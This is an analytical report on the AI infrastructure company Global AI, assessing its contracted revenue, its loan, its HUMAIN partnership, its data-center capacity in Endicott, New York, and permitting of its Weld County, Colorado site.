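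The same analysis compares the largest commitments from AI labs with the annual revenue of the companies that received them. The ratio was 9.9 for Oracle and 3,133 for Nscale, the data center developer. Nscale's revenue has since grown quickly, to $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). A high ratio is normal for a young company that signs customers before it builds. It means that nearly all of the contracted revenue depends on future construction, not that the contracts are weak.

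A letter of intent describes a deal that two sides hope to make, usually without binding them to it. Two such documents concern HUMAIN, Global AI's Saudi partner. In October 2025, PIF, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, announced a non-binding term sheet for Aramco to buy part of HUMAIN from PIF. They completed that deal about a year later. In January 2026, HUMAIN signed a framework with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund for up to $1.2 billion. TRENDS MENA's *Saudi’s Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* called the framework non-binding, although its headline suggested that HUMAIN had the money. By November the fund had signed loans for up to $667 million, which Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) described as just over half of the original amount. Nearly half of the framework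 was therefore still uncommitted ten months after it was signed.

Global AI uses the word "contracted", which ought to exclude letters of intent, though the public has no way to check.

### Terms that change the value of a contract

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for all the capacity it reserved, even if it doesn't use it. If the customer in the example above used 70% of the cluster and paid only for that, the $1 billion contract would bring in $700 million. Global AI probably insists on take-or-pay terms because it can't rent a single-tenant customer's idle machines to anyone else.

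Prepayments make a contract safer for the provider. A customer that pays 20% of a $1 billion contract in advance provides $200 million toward buying the chips, so the provider can borrow less. The customer also has more to lose by walking away. But the provider hasn't earned the prepayment yet and may have to return it if it never delivers the machines.

Termination rights make contracted revenue less certain. If the customer can leave after three years without a fee, only $600 million of the $1 billion is firm. The customer is most likely to leave when it can rent similar machines for less elsewhere, which is also when the provider would have the most trouble replacing the income. These rights matter particularly for a company that sells to governments. US federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience, and their contracts often depend on money that Congress approves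 one year at a time. A government that is very unlikely to go bankrupt may still be able to cancel.

Delivery conditions are probably the most important terms for Global AI. Customers normally start paying only once the machines are installed and have passed their tests, and many contracts let the customer cancel if the provider is too late. A provider with a firm contract and a wealthy customer can therefore still end up with no revenue, for example if a utility connects the power a year late.

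Delays also reduce the value of contracts that remain in force. At a discount rate of 9%, $5.2 billion paid in five equal annual amounts is worth about $4.0 billion today if service starts immediately and about $3.4 billion if it starts in two years.

Global AI has not disclosed its terms on any of these points. In the February interview with SiliconANGLE, Issa said that 500 MW of capacity would "be gone within a couple of days", but that is a sales forecast and does not show how firmly existing customers are bound.

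### What "built and delivered" can mean

Global AI has yet to deliver the infrastructure that accounts for 84% of its $6.2 billion in contracted revenue. It probably still has to earn most of the other $1 billion too.

Global AI announced in mid-March 2026 that it had completed its GB300 deployment at Endicott. If the $1 billion is the value of five-year contracts for those machines, they bring in $200 million a year, and Global AI would have earned about $80 million by 10 August, when it announced the loan. With three-year contracts, it would have earned about $134 million. Either way, it would still have had roughly nine-tenths of the "delivered" revenue left to earn. The $6.2 billion total would be 19 to 31 times annual revenue, well above Oracle's ratio and far below Nscale's.

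It's also possible that Global AI sold some machines outright, since Issa spoke of building systems that HUMAIN could own. A company that sells equipment can recognize most of the price on delivery, so in that case much of the $1 billion could already be revenue. But $1 billion spread over the 7,000 GPUs that Global AI said it was deploying in March is about $143,000 each. That is probably well above the price of the hardware, so long rental contracts fit the figure better.

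If the contracts are for rentals, the delivered part of the business could probably support the loan. It would bring in $200 million a year before running costs, compared with loan payments of about $113 million in the earlier worked example.

### A plausibility check on the price

The figures that Global AI has published allow a rough check of whether $1 billion is a reasonable amount for what it has installed. This is only an estimate, because the company has not linked the $1 billion to the 7,000 GPUs. Customers usually pay for GPUs by the hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

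*price per GPU-hour = contract value ÷ (number of GPUs × years × 8,760)*

For 7,000 GPUs over five years, that gives:

*$1 billion ÷ (7,000 × 5 × 8,760) ≈ $3.26*

Over three years, the price would be $5.44. Axe Compute, which also rents out GPUs, has disclosed contracts that come to about $3.72 and $4.29 by the same arithmetic. Global AI's $1 billion would match those prices if its contracts lasted 3.8 to 4.4 years, which is an ordinary length in this business.

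A contract between Boost Run, another GPU cloud company, and Cohere, an AI developer, gives some support to the method. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* reports that the contract runs for five years. The $525.6 million total is exactly $12,000 per hour over that term, so the two companies probably set a price per GPU-hour and multiplied it by the number of GPUs and hours. The contract could cover 4,000 GPUs at $3 per hour, for instance, or 3,000 at $4.

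The GPU count is the weakest part of the estimate. Global AI had GB200 racks at Endicott before the GB300s arrived, but it has not disclosed how many. It may also have installed more machines between March and August. A higher count would lower the implied price.

| GPUs behind the $1 billion | Three-year contracts | Five-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | $5.44 an hour | $3.26 an hour |
| 10,000 | $3.81 an hour | $2.28 an hour |

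All four prices are far below the $10.85 an hour that EconoTimes gave for the B300 in late November. Customers who commit to thousands of GPUs for years would expect a large discount from the price of short-term rentals, and Global AI may have signed its contracts when GPU rents were lower. If its customers are paying between a fifth and a half of the current market price, they have little reason to leave. The risk for Global AI is that rents fall below the contract price before the contracts end.

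The $1 billion is therefore believable. By the same arithmetic, the remaining $5.2 billion would require about 36,400 more GPUs, or about 506 NVL72 racks, if it comes from contracts with the same length and price. That is more than five times the deployment Global AI announced in March. At Axe Compute's prices and over five years, Global AI would need between 28,000 and 32,000 more GPUs. It plans to use Vera Rubin GPUs next, and might need fewer still if customers pay more for each one. But at any reasonable price, the company would have to build several times as much as it has built so far.

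### The HUMAIN partnership

HUMAIN is the only possible customer that Global AI has named. PIF launched it in May 2025 to build data centers, sell cloud computing and develop AI models, including ALLaM, an Arabic language model. Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* that HUMAIN hoped to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034.

On 19 November 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, HUMAIN (2025) announced a "strategic partnership" with Global AI. The two companies "plan to deliver" large-scale data center and computing capacity in the United States. The planned campus would use liquid-cooled Nvidia machines, starting with the GB300 generation, and would be isolated from outside networks. The companies didn't give a price, number of GPUs, power capacity, location or opening date.

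HUMAIN gave much more detail about its other deals at around that time. Kahn lists a plan with Nvidia and Amazon to put 150,000 chips in Riyadh, a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia for xAI, a $10 billion agreement with AMD for another 500 MW, and 200 MW of Qualcomm chips. Some of these were also only plans, but the lack of similar detail about the Global AI project suggests that the two companies had not settled its size when they announced it.

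Global AI sounded more definite in its own release on 3 December, writing that the two companies were building the campus and calling it one of the country's most advanced. It still gave no contract value or site. It also reported that GB300 racks had arrived in New York, but did not say that HUMAIN would use them.

The two announcements suggest several different roles for HUMAIN. Both describe the companies as developing the capacity together, which makes HUMAIN a co-developer. In the December release, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, spoke of "HUMAIN's AI systems" running on American infrastructure, which suggests that HUMAIN is a customer. Issa's remark about systems that HUMAIN could "operate, and own" fits a buyer better. According to the November announcement, the campus would serve businesses, public bodies and AI developers, so HUMAIN may plan to rent the computing to others,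 as it does with data centers in Saudi Arabia.

HUMAIN is probably meant to be both a co-developer and a customer. If HUMAIN rents GPUs, its contract counts toward the $6.2 billion, but any money it puts into the campus for a share of the profits is an investment, not revenue. Neither company has published a binding contract or said that HUMAIN accounts for any of the $6.2 billion. Global AI's March 2026 release and Pulse 2.0's account of the August loan don't mention HUMAIN.

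HUMAIN has reasons to want computing in the United States, even though it would probably cost more there. According to Kahn, Saudi Arabia believes it can run AI software for 30% less than the American price. But HUMAIN can't always get the chips there. The US Commerce Department approved tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the week of the forum. The following September, Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that Saudi Arabia still lacked the export status that lets the Emirati company G42 buy advanced chips without a license. GPUs that stay in New York or Colorado avoid that obstacle. The Gulf has also become a more dangerous place to keep expensive machines. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

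### HUMAIN's finances in 2026

HUMAIN raised a lot of money in 2026, but most of it seems to be for Saudi Arabia. The largest amount came from Aramco, which completed its purchase of 49% of the company in November, while PIF kept 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reported that Aramco would pay the cash into HUMAIN itself during 2026 and also contribute computing and other digital assets.

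The National Infrastructure Fund's $667 million consists of two loans. One provides up to $293.3 million for GPUs that need about 25 MW, and the other provides up to $373.3 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the money is for data centers in the kingdom. HUMAIN also has some wealth outside its data center business, since EnterpriseAM described it as a significant minority shareholder in the company formed by the merger of SpaceX and xAI.

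HUMAIN's plans are expensive compared with these sums. In September it aimed for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing in Saudi Arabia by 2030, and by November its 2030 target was 3 gigawatts of data center capacity. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal estimated that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion would need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers delivered only about half the capacity they had announced.

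Martin (2026) also reported, in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, that a cash squeeze and falling returns had led PIF to press the companies it created to rely less on state money. Amin was hiring staff to prepare HUMAIN for a stock market listing in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Hancock added that HUMAIN was seeking investors for a $2.5 billion fund to build more Saudi data centers. HUMAIN's separate venture fund, which Amin said could exceed $10 billion, will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom.

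For Global AI, HUMAIN would therefore be a customer with very rich owners and many other uses for its money. A lender would want to know whether PIF or Aramco had guaranteed the payments, because shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's bills. The available accounts don't mention a guarantee or give HUMAIN's revenue or profit, so its ability to pay from its own business is unknown. If money ran short, HUMAIN would probably protect its Saudi projects first. That risk looks smaller after the Aramco deal than it did in September, but it would still matter for a five-year contract.

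### Other customers and concentration

Global AI has no other publicly known customers. Its December release listed the kinds of customer the company wanted, including government agencies, utilities and developers of advanced AI models. Issa has said that businesses are signing multiyear contracts, without naming any.

Some of Global AI's competitors disclose more. Dina lists eight GMI customers, and Cohere is publicly named in the Boost Run deal. Lambda (2026) withheld its customer's name in August but described the customer as investment-grade. Global AI has not said that the customers behind the $6.2 billion are investment-grade. Some may have asked for secrecy, which would be natural for organizations that want isolated computing. Global AI could still publish the number of customers, their average credit rating or the largest customer's share of the revenue without naming anyone.

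That last figure would show customer concentration, the share of a company's income that comes from a few buyers. Global AI's is probably high because it sells large isolated systems to one customer at a time. A single organization could be renting everything it has installed at Endicott. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAIN's contract with another supplier, the Saudi data center company MIS, had grown from 50 MW to 250 MW and was worth more than $2.34 billion, about seven times MIS's 2025 revenue. One contract of that size would be 38% of Global AI's $6.2 billion in contracted revenue.

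A stock market listing would reveal some of this, though perhaps less than investors would like. American rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but the test counts only revenue already recognized. A customer that had signed for most of the undelivered $5.2 billion might not have paid for any service yet, in which case the rule would not require the company to disclose it.

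Lenders may not mind heavy reliance on one customer if that customer is as creditworthy as Meta and its contract lasts until Global AI has repaid the loan. Shareholders face more risk because their returns also depend on what happens after the first contracts end. A customer that rents most of a company's machines can demand a much lower price to renew, particularly if the company built the site around that customer's needs.

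## Capacity in megawatts and what the money can buy

Global AI can't collect most of the $6.2 billion until it installs many more machines, each of which needs electricity and cooling. Its goal of 1 GW by the end of 2029 is more than 60 times the 16 MW it started with. But companies use "capacity" to mean several different things, and some of what they count is years away from producing revenue.

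### What a megawatt can refer to

Critical IT load is the electrical power available to the computers and the storage and network switches that serve them. It is the best guide to how much computing a company can sell. Total site power is higher because it includes overhead, mainly cooling and the backup systems that keep a site running through power cuts (Scott, 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government). If overhead adds 25%, a site with 16 MW of critical IT load draws 20 MW.

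The capacity of a site's grid connection is the most power the local utility has agreed to deliver. A site can use more if it generates some of its own power. Developers often wait years for a connection, and many requests never lead to a building. New York's grid operator had nearly 12 GW of requests in its queue in May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

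Planned capacity is what a company intends to build. Contracted capacity can mean either power that a utility or landlord has agreed to supply or computing that a customer has agreed to rent. Both can be far larger than the capacity in operation. For example, Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had 0.6 GW operating in April 2026. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centers, projected that the program would exceed 9 GW by 2029.

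### The roadmap of March 2026

In its March release, Global AI listed an "initial critical IT load" of 16 MW and planned to reach 100 MW during 2026, 250 MW in 2027 and 1 GW by the end of 2029. One gigawatt would power about 750,000 American homes, according to CFi.CN's *摩根大通领投AI新企44亿美元债务融资* (2026).

These are probably running totals, since the release describes 1 GW as the goal for the whole company. One line could also mean that Global AI will add 250 MW in 2027 and another 1 GW in 2029. The release doesn't assign the 100 MW to Endicott alone, though some reports have, and it mentions plans to install Vera Rubin racks across the company's American sites.

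The 16 MW figure helps to settle what Global AI meant by "7000 GB300s". At the 150 kilowatts per rack that Issa mentioned, the 97 racks needed for 7,000 GPUs would draw:

*97 racks × 150 kilowatts ≈ 14.6 MW*

The 7,000 GPUs would draw about 14.6 MW, and the remaining 1.4 MW of the 16 MW could supply switches, storage and a few older machines. The 7,000 figure must refer to GPUs because 7,000 racks would contain 504,000 GPUs and draw about 1,050 MW, more than Global AI plans to have in 2029.

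The close match also suggests that Global AI had few other machines at Endicott in March. Nine more racks would have used up the remaining power, so the site can't have held many of the company's older GB200 racks unless the 16 MW excludes them. A total of 10,000 GPUs, for example, would have needed about 21 MW.

### The Endicott site

Global AI's data center is on the Huron Campus, the former IBM complex in Endicott. The campus covers 130 acres, according to The Agency, Broome County's economic development body, which in August 2025 announced a state-supported plan to modernize it. Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee company, owns the property. Joseph (2026) reported for the local radio station WNBF that five large IBM buildings had been torn down the year before to make room for new development, so Global AI may have space to expand.

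Data Center Map lists the site at 32 MW across two buildings, twice the figure in the March release. The directory doesn't define its figure, which may be the critical IT load that both buildings could hold when full, or the total power supply with some to spare. It is less likely to be the load now running, because Global AI would have had good reason to announce a doubling of capacity.

The local utility, New York State Electric & Gas (NYSEG), supplies the campus through a substation on Clark Street. In February 2026, workers began building a natural gas plant in the parking lot beside it. The developer, Bloom Energy, makes fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Early plans were for 8 MW in an area about 150 feet square, but the finished plant has a capacity of 9.36 MW, a little under half of the 20 MW that Endicott would draw with 25% overhead.

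Chris Pelto, who manages the campus for Phoenix, said in February that future tenants would need the extra electricity. A month later, a Bloom representative told Joseph that the plant would supply Global AI's data center. Both could be right, because a plant that serves Global AI would leave more of the substation's power for everyone else.

In early May, people on Endicott's North Side and in neighboring Endwell complained of a constant, loud mechanical noise. The village fire marshal, Brian Botsford, told Joseph that it came from a large generator workers were using to put a steady load on the new system during tests. He expected the tests to be short, so the complaints are poor evidence of how loud the plant would be in normal use. It was unclear at the time when the plant would start producing power.

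Electricity will probably limit Endicott's growth for several years. Broome County's executive, Jason Garnar, told Joseph in April that NYSEG would take a few years to provide the additional power needed by companies moving to the county. Garnar expected more of them to generate their own, but a month later there were apparently no plans for another fuel-cell plant in the county. To reach 100 MW at Endicott alone, Global AI would need another 84 MW for its computers, or the output of about nine more plants the size of the existing one. Cooling would require additional power.

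### What was running by late 2026

Global AI's latest figure for capacity in use is the 16 MW from March, though the company may have added to it since. On 1 December, The Whale 99.1 FM's *Work Getting Underway on New Project at IBM's Endicott "Birthplace"* (2026) reported that dozens of trucks had delivered equipment to the Huron Campus, where it sat in a fenced-in area watched by a security guard. The report doesn't identify the owner, and Phoenix's president did not return a call. The equipment could belong to Global AI or to another tenant.

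The Colorado site can't have contributed anything. Weld County's commissioners approved its permit only in September (Wilson, 2026, *Weld County commissioners approve permit for Global AI data center*), and the data center was still a plan on 1 December (Heltzell, 2026, *GlobalAI buys Windsor land for $62M as Broe ends data-center opposition*).

Global AI therefore looks very unlikely to reach 100 MW by the end of 2026. Even if Endicott had 32 MW of computers running, the company would have less than a third of its target. It could rent the rest in other companies' data centers, but it hasn't named any sites. Companies in this industry often miss such targets. A miss would matter most to customers whose contracts have a delivery deadline and to anyone who treated 1 GW by 2029 as a forecast.

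### New York's permit pause

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which pauses certain state permits for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The paused permits come from the Department of Environmental Conservation and include some for air, wetlands and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Local permits can go ahead, and so can state applications that the department judged complete before 14 July.

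The order has no fixed deadline. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), it runs until another state agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, so the July 2027 end date reported in WAMC's *Kenwood data center developers try to assuage community concerns* is an estimate.

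Endicott is below the 50 MW threshold at either 16 MW or 32 MW. An expansion could take it over, because the state would probably count the old and new parts of a site together. The lawyer for DataBank, which wants to add 15 MW to a data center in Rockland County, seems to have allowed for this by arguing that the order didn't apply because both phases combined would stay under 50 MW (Rockland County Business Journal, 2026). The threshold is based on what a facility can consume, so cooling presumably counts too. With 25% overhead, Endicott could have up to about 40 MW of critical IT load, two and a half times the March figure, before the pause applied.

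The pause would affect a larger expansion only if it needed one of the paused permits. Installing racks in an existing building might not require one, but adding generators or building on open land could. If Global AI intended to put the full 100 MW at Endicott, the pause would be a serious obstacle. DLA Piper notes that the order has no exemption for projects already under construction.

Smaller projects can also run into trouble locally. Orangetown's planning board voted unanimously to give DataBank's expansion a deeper environmental review, even though its lawyer considered the expansion exempt from the state's pause.

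A bill awaiting Hochul's decision could matter more to Endicott because it applies to smaller sites. The legislature passed it in June, and it was still on its way to the governor on 2 December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). The bill classes any data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more as large. An existing large data center that added 20 MW would have to fund benefits for its host community, such as energy upgrades for homes, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Builders would also have to pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel. Projects that started construction before the bill took effect would be exempt, which gives Global AI a reason to begin any expansion early.

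### What $441 million could build

The best public comparison for cost is another AI data center in New York State, which the neocloud Fluidstack runs at a former coal plant on Lake Ontario. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that the site has 100 MW of IT power, built at a capital cost of $3.8 billion, and will grow to 436 MW for a total of $16.5 billion. Both figures come to about $38 million per megawatt. A second entry for the campus in Epoch AI's directory lists $1.6 billion for 42 MW, which is about the same rate. Epoch AI produced both entries, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

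At $38 million per megawatt, $441 million would pay for 11.6 MW. Each NVL72 rack, including its share of the building and the power and cooling equipment, would cost about $6.3 million, so the loan would cover around 70 racks, or 5,000 GPUs. If the loan covered only 70% of the cost and shareholders provided the rest, the project could be about 16.6 MW.

| Stage of the roadmap | Capacity added | Estimated cost | Share that $441 million covers |
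|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 MW to 100 MW, in 2026 | 84 MW | $3.2 billion | 14% |
| To 250 MW, in 2027 | 150 MW | $5.7 billion | 8% |
| To 1 GW, by the end of 2029 | 750 MW | $28.5 billion | 1.5% |
| Whole roadmap | 984 MW | $37.4 billion | 1.2% |

If lenders again covered 70% of the cost, Global AI would need about $2.2 billion in loans and nearly $1 billion from shareholders or customer prepayments just to reach 100 MW. CFi.CN's headline misstated the August loan as $4.4 billion, ten times its actual size. A $4.4 billion loan would have paid for the first stage.

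These estimates could be too low. Stargate's budget of $500 billion for a little over 9 GW is close to $56 million per megawatt, and at that price $441 million would build only 8 MW. But the companies may not spend all of that headline budget on the capacity that Epoch AI counted, and Global AI could save money where it reuses buildings, as at Endicott. In either case, the loan would cover about 1% of the roadmap.

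The loan fits the capacity Global AI had already built much better. At Lake Mariner's cost per megawatt, the 16 MW at Endicott would have cost $608 million, and a loan for 70% of that would be $426 million. Global AI may therefore have borrowed against machines that were already running, which would let it spend the cash on new ones. Lenders would like this because the construction risk is over. This is a guess, since the company hasn't disclosed the collateral and Endicott's true cost could be quite different.

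If customers agreed to pay $1 billion for the first 16 MW, the full $6.2 billion in signed contracts would pay for about 99 MW at the same price. Global AI may therefore have customers for almost all of the 100 MW in the roadmap's first stage, but few for the 900 MW after that. To fill 1 GW on the same terms, it would need $62.5 billion in contracts.

Whether those contracts are profitable depends heavily on construction costs. At $1 billion for 16 MW, customers pay $62.5 million per megawatt over the life of their contracts. Building at Lake Mariner's cost would leave about $24 million of that for electricity, staff and interest. Building at Stargate's cost would leave less than $7 million, which is probably too little, so Global AI would have to rely on renting out the same machines again after the first contracts ended.

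### Whether Global AI is a hyperscaler

When it announced the loan, Global AI repeated its claim to be a hyperscaler. Hyperscale data centers are very large, but definitions vary. Scott defines one as having at least 5,000 servers, 100,000 square feet and a rating of about 100 MW. Davis Wright Tremaine also uses 100 MW as the typical minimum, while Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) applies the term to the facilities of 50 MW or more that New York's order covers.

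Endicott is too small to be hyperscale by any of these standards. An NVL72 rack contains 18 servers, so 97 racks have about 1,750. Server count is a slightly unfair measure because each of these servers does far more work than an ordinary one, but the site also falls short on power. Its 16 MW is more than the 5 to 10 MW that Scott gives for a typical company's own data center, but less than the 40 MW that the average American data center used in 2025.

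| Site or company | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI at Endicott | 16 MW | Running in March 2026 |
| Fluidstack at Lake Mariner | 100 MW | Running in July 2026 |
| Stargate at Abilene, Texas | 600 MW | Running in April 2026 |
| Global AI, all sites | 1,000 MW | Goal for the end of 2029 |
| Stargate, all American sites | More than 9,000 MW | Projected for 2029 |

Global AI's claim to have the largest GB300 cluster in New York State can still be true. Epoch AI estimates that Lake Mariner, which has six times the power, uses Google chips and an earlier generation of Nvidia chips rather than GB300s.

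The established hyperscalers are larger still. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had added more than 3.8 GW of power in 12 months. At that rate, Amazon was adding Endicott's capacity about every two days. Google built what Scott calls the first hyperscale data center in Oregon in 2006, and it now covers 1.3 million square feet. Microsoft reported in July 2025 that it had more than 400 data centers in 70 regions, while Global AI has one site known to be running and another planned.

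Global AI's capacity is also small compared with that of the companies that train the largest models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that, if current trends hold, the biggest training run in two years could use the equivalent of 2.5 million of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. Lake Mariner gets the equivalent of about 1,300 H100s from each megawatt. At the same efficiency, Endicott would have the equivalent of about 21,000, less than 1% of what that run could use. That is still plenty for a government or business that wants to adapt an existing model and run it for its own staff.

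Global AI's services also differ from those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell storage and databases as well as computing and can move spare capacity to whichever customer needs it. Global AI's single-tenant contracts prevent it from moving capacity this way, so it lacks the flexibility that makes a very large cloud efficient.

Other neoclouds also use the word "hyperscaler." Nscale (2026) called itself "the hyperscaler engineered for AI" when it announced about $3 billion in financing for sites in Texas and North Carolina, nearly seven times Global AI's loan. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan on the same day as Global AI's, according to Global Data Center Hub. If the word only means a company that builds large sites for AI, Nscale and CoreWeave both have a better claim to it than Global AI.

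The label makes more sense as a description of how Global AI wants to work. Hyperscalers design many of their own data centers and arrange the land, power and cooling themselves, and Global AI says it does the same for customers who need isolated systems. Endicott is a weak example because Phoenix owns the campus and Bloom developed the fuel-cell plant. Colorado is a better example because Global AI is assembling land there for its own site. Heltzell reported that this included a $62 million purchase.

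Reaching 1 GW by 2029 would be a real achievement for a company founded in 2024, and it would put Global AI well past the usual threshold for a hyperscale site. But the largest companies are growing quickly too. A single Ohio campus that Nvidia is helping to secure for OpenAI will start at 4.25 GW, according to *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026). That is more than four times Global AI's target for all its sites combined.

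## Permission, power and water for the Colorado site

Global AI's Endicott site can't grow much until it gets more electricity, so the company's larger targets depend heavily on its second site, a former factory complex between Windsor and Greeley in Weld County, Colorado. To run computers there, the company needs the land, a permit to use it as a data center, a utility's promise of power, and the power itself. A developer can have any of the first three for years without getting the next.

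A land-use permit settles what an owner may do on a property, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply electricity. To get power, developers usually start with a will-serve letter, in which a utility states that it is prepared to supply the property. The letter can come long before engineers have worked out which lines and substations the customer needs. At Colorado Springs Utilities, which serves a different part of the state, a large customer must go through a study and a queue, and pay for any new infrastructure the utility requires, before service begins.

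| Step | What it gives the developer | Global AI's position in Weld County |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Control of the property and use of its existing permits | Owner since late 2025 |
| Land-use permit | The right to run a data center, under conditions | Approved on 9 September 2026 for 41 acres |
| Will-serve letter | A utility's statement that it is prepared to supply power | In hand by 9 September, for 35 MW according to the company |
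| Delivered power | The ability to run the machines | No sign of it by early December |

### The purchase and the county's new rules

Global AI bought 438 acres for about $15.6 million, or roughly $36,000 an acre. Eastman Kodak once ran the complex on the site, and Carestream Health, a medical imaging company, had it more recently. In March 2026, Weld County's planning director, David Eisenbraun, told The Collegian (2026), Colorado State University's student newspaper, that the county knew of "early, conceptual discussions" but had received no formal proposal. Around then, Naked Denver described a plan to start with 18 to 24 MW in the existing buildings and expand to 50 or 60 MW, with 1 GW as a long-term goal.

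Weld County's zoning code did not yet mention data centers. Under an early draft of new rules, county staff could have approved one in any industrial zone through an administrative review, and developers could have applied to build on farmland. In late February, Weld County (2026) announced that the commissioners had postponed their final vote until 6 April to allow more study and public comment. On 26 March, Weld County (2026) said the update was "not about any specific project", though Global AI had by then owned its land for months.

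The final rules were stricter. Weld County (2026) reported that the commissioners passed them 4 to 1 after about three hours of public comment. The rules ban data centers on agricultural land and require a Use by Special Review permit in the light industrial zone, which includes Global AI's site. The commissioners decide on these permits after a public hearing. Commissioner Scott James, who cast the only vote against the rules, supported data centers but wanted to make all of them use cooling systems that need much less water, according to KUNC's *Weld County is embracing the AI data center boom* (2026).

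Weld County's *Ordinance #2026-01* (2026), which took effect on 15 April, requires applicants to provide proof of water and a will-serve letter from the local electricity provider. It also limits noise at the property boundary to 65 decibels on the C scale, in addition to the county's ordinary limits on the A scale. The A scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so it can understate the hum of large fans and chillers, most of which the C scale counts.

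The ordinance does not limit a data center's electrical load, but its definition of a data center includes backup power only if the total is below 50 MW. That is enough for the 27.5 MW Global AI plans in its first phase. A campus of several hundred megawatts with full backup would probably need separate approval for its generators.

### Work without the right permits

In late April, Global AI applied to put a data center inside an existing building. Angela Snyder, the county's planning manager, told The Collegian that the company could already do a lot there because the site had an approved site plan and building permits. The county put requests for data center construction on hold until Global AI complied with the new ordinance.

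Global AI did some work at the site without permits, and Weld County issued stop-work orders. BizWest's *Weld cites GlobalAI for unpermitted work at data-center site* (2026) reported on 3 August that inspectors would visit to check whether the company had corrected several building code violations. The Energy Mag's *Global AI Wins Colorado Data Center Permit Amid Power, Water Disputes*, which summarizes reporting by the Greeley Tribune, lists four activities that went beyond earlier permits for repairs. Global AI at first planned to appeal the citations, but Heltzell's *GlobalAI drops Weld appeal, will work to cure violations* (2026) reported on 20 August that it had dropped the appeal.

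David Foster, an attorney for Global AI, argued that the county changed its rules after the company had applied for permits and received some of them. He said the company showed good faith by amending its application and going through the new review. His argument has some merit, since the county had no data center rules when Global AI bought the land. But the change is a poor excuse for any work the company did after the first stop-work order. Bonnie Jackson, a county resident, told The Collegian that she hoped the company would face more than a fine "that they surely can pay".

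When Global AI announced its loan on 10 August, it had land in Colorado but no permit to run a data center there, and the citations had been reported a week earlier. Lenders had little reason to count on income from the site, so they probably relied mainly on Endicott.

### The vote on 9 September

Weld County's *Notice of Hearing* (2026), dated 12 August, scheduled the planning commission's hearing for 1 September and the commissioners' hearing for 23 September. The commissioners voted on 9 September, according to Direct Message News' *Weld County, Colorado just approved what would be the state's largest AI* (2026), which cites the county's announcement. Other reporters give the same date. The notice warned that hearings might be postponed, but not that one might be held early. It's unclear why the county held the commissioners' hearing two weeks early.

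The change gave opponents less time to prepare. Patricia Garcia-Nelson, a local environmental activist, told Denver7 that she had learned of the project only a day before the previous week's hearing. When commissioners asked whether the company had contacted people living nearby, its representative replied, "No, maybe that's a fault."

The hearing lasted eight hours, and most of the public speakers opposed the project. The county had received more than 400 written comments. Garcia-Nelson worried that the data center would strain the grid and raise other customers' bills, and pointed out that the company was only two years old and had no track record in Colorado. Jeanette Rampone Gulder, who lives about two miles from the site, had earlier told KUNC she was concerned about noise, wildlife along the Poudre River and water use during a drought.

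Marc Savela of the developer Broe Real Estate Group said that 600 acres immediately west of the site were zoned for 2,000 homes and that people didn't want to live next to data centers. Broe had its own investment to protect, but future residents would have the same complaint if the site proved loud.

The commissioners saw the project as a sensible reuse of an industrial property. James, who chairs the board, told the hearing that it would restore some economic activity to a complex that had been vacant for years, though less than Kodak had provided. He also argued that the aerospace and military industries now depend on AI. Lynette Peppler said she had visited sites and done her own research to get over her worries about water, electricity and noise. She lives next to an industrial center and said she could end up living next to a data center.

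The case for reuse is fairly strong for the first phase, because the building already exists and Eisenbraun told KUNC that he knew of no planned changes to its exterior. The case is much weaker for a 1 GW campus, which would need a lot of new construction, but the commissioners didn't approve one. Their permit covers 41 acres, less than a tenth of what Global AI bought in 2025, and the company must return to the county for further review before expanding.

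Global AI expects the project to create about 1,500 construction jobs and 200 long-term ones. In its April application, the company projected at most 150 people on site per day during construction and as few as 18 workers afterward. The county expects the first phase to employ about 20 people. The larger figures probably include later phases, so most of the permanent jobs depend on approvals the company doesn't have. Property taxes will likely benefit the county more than the jobs.

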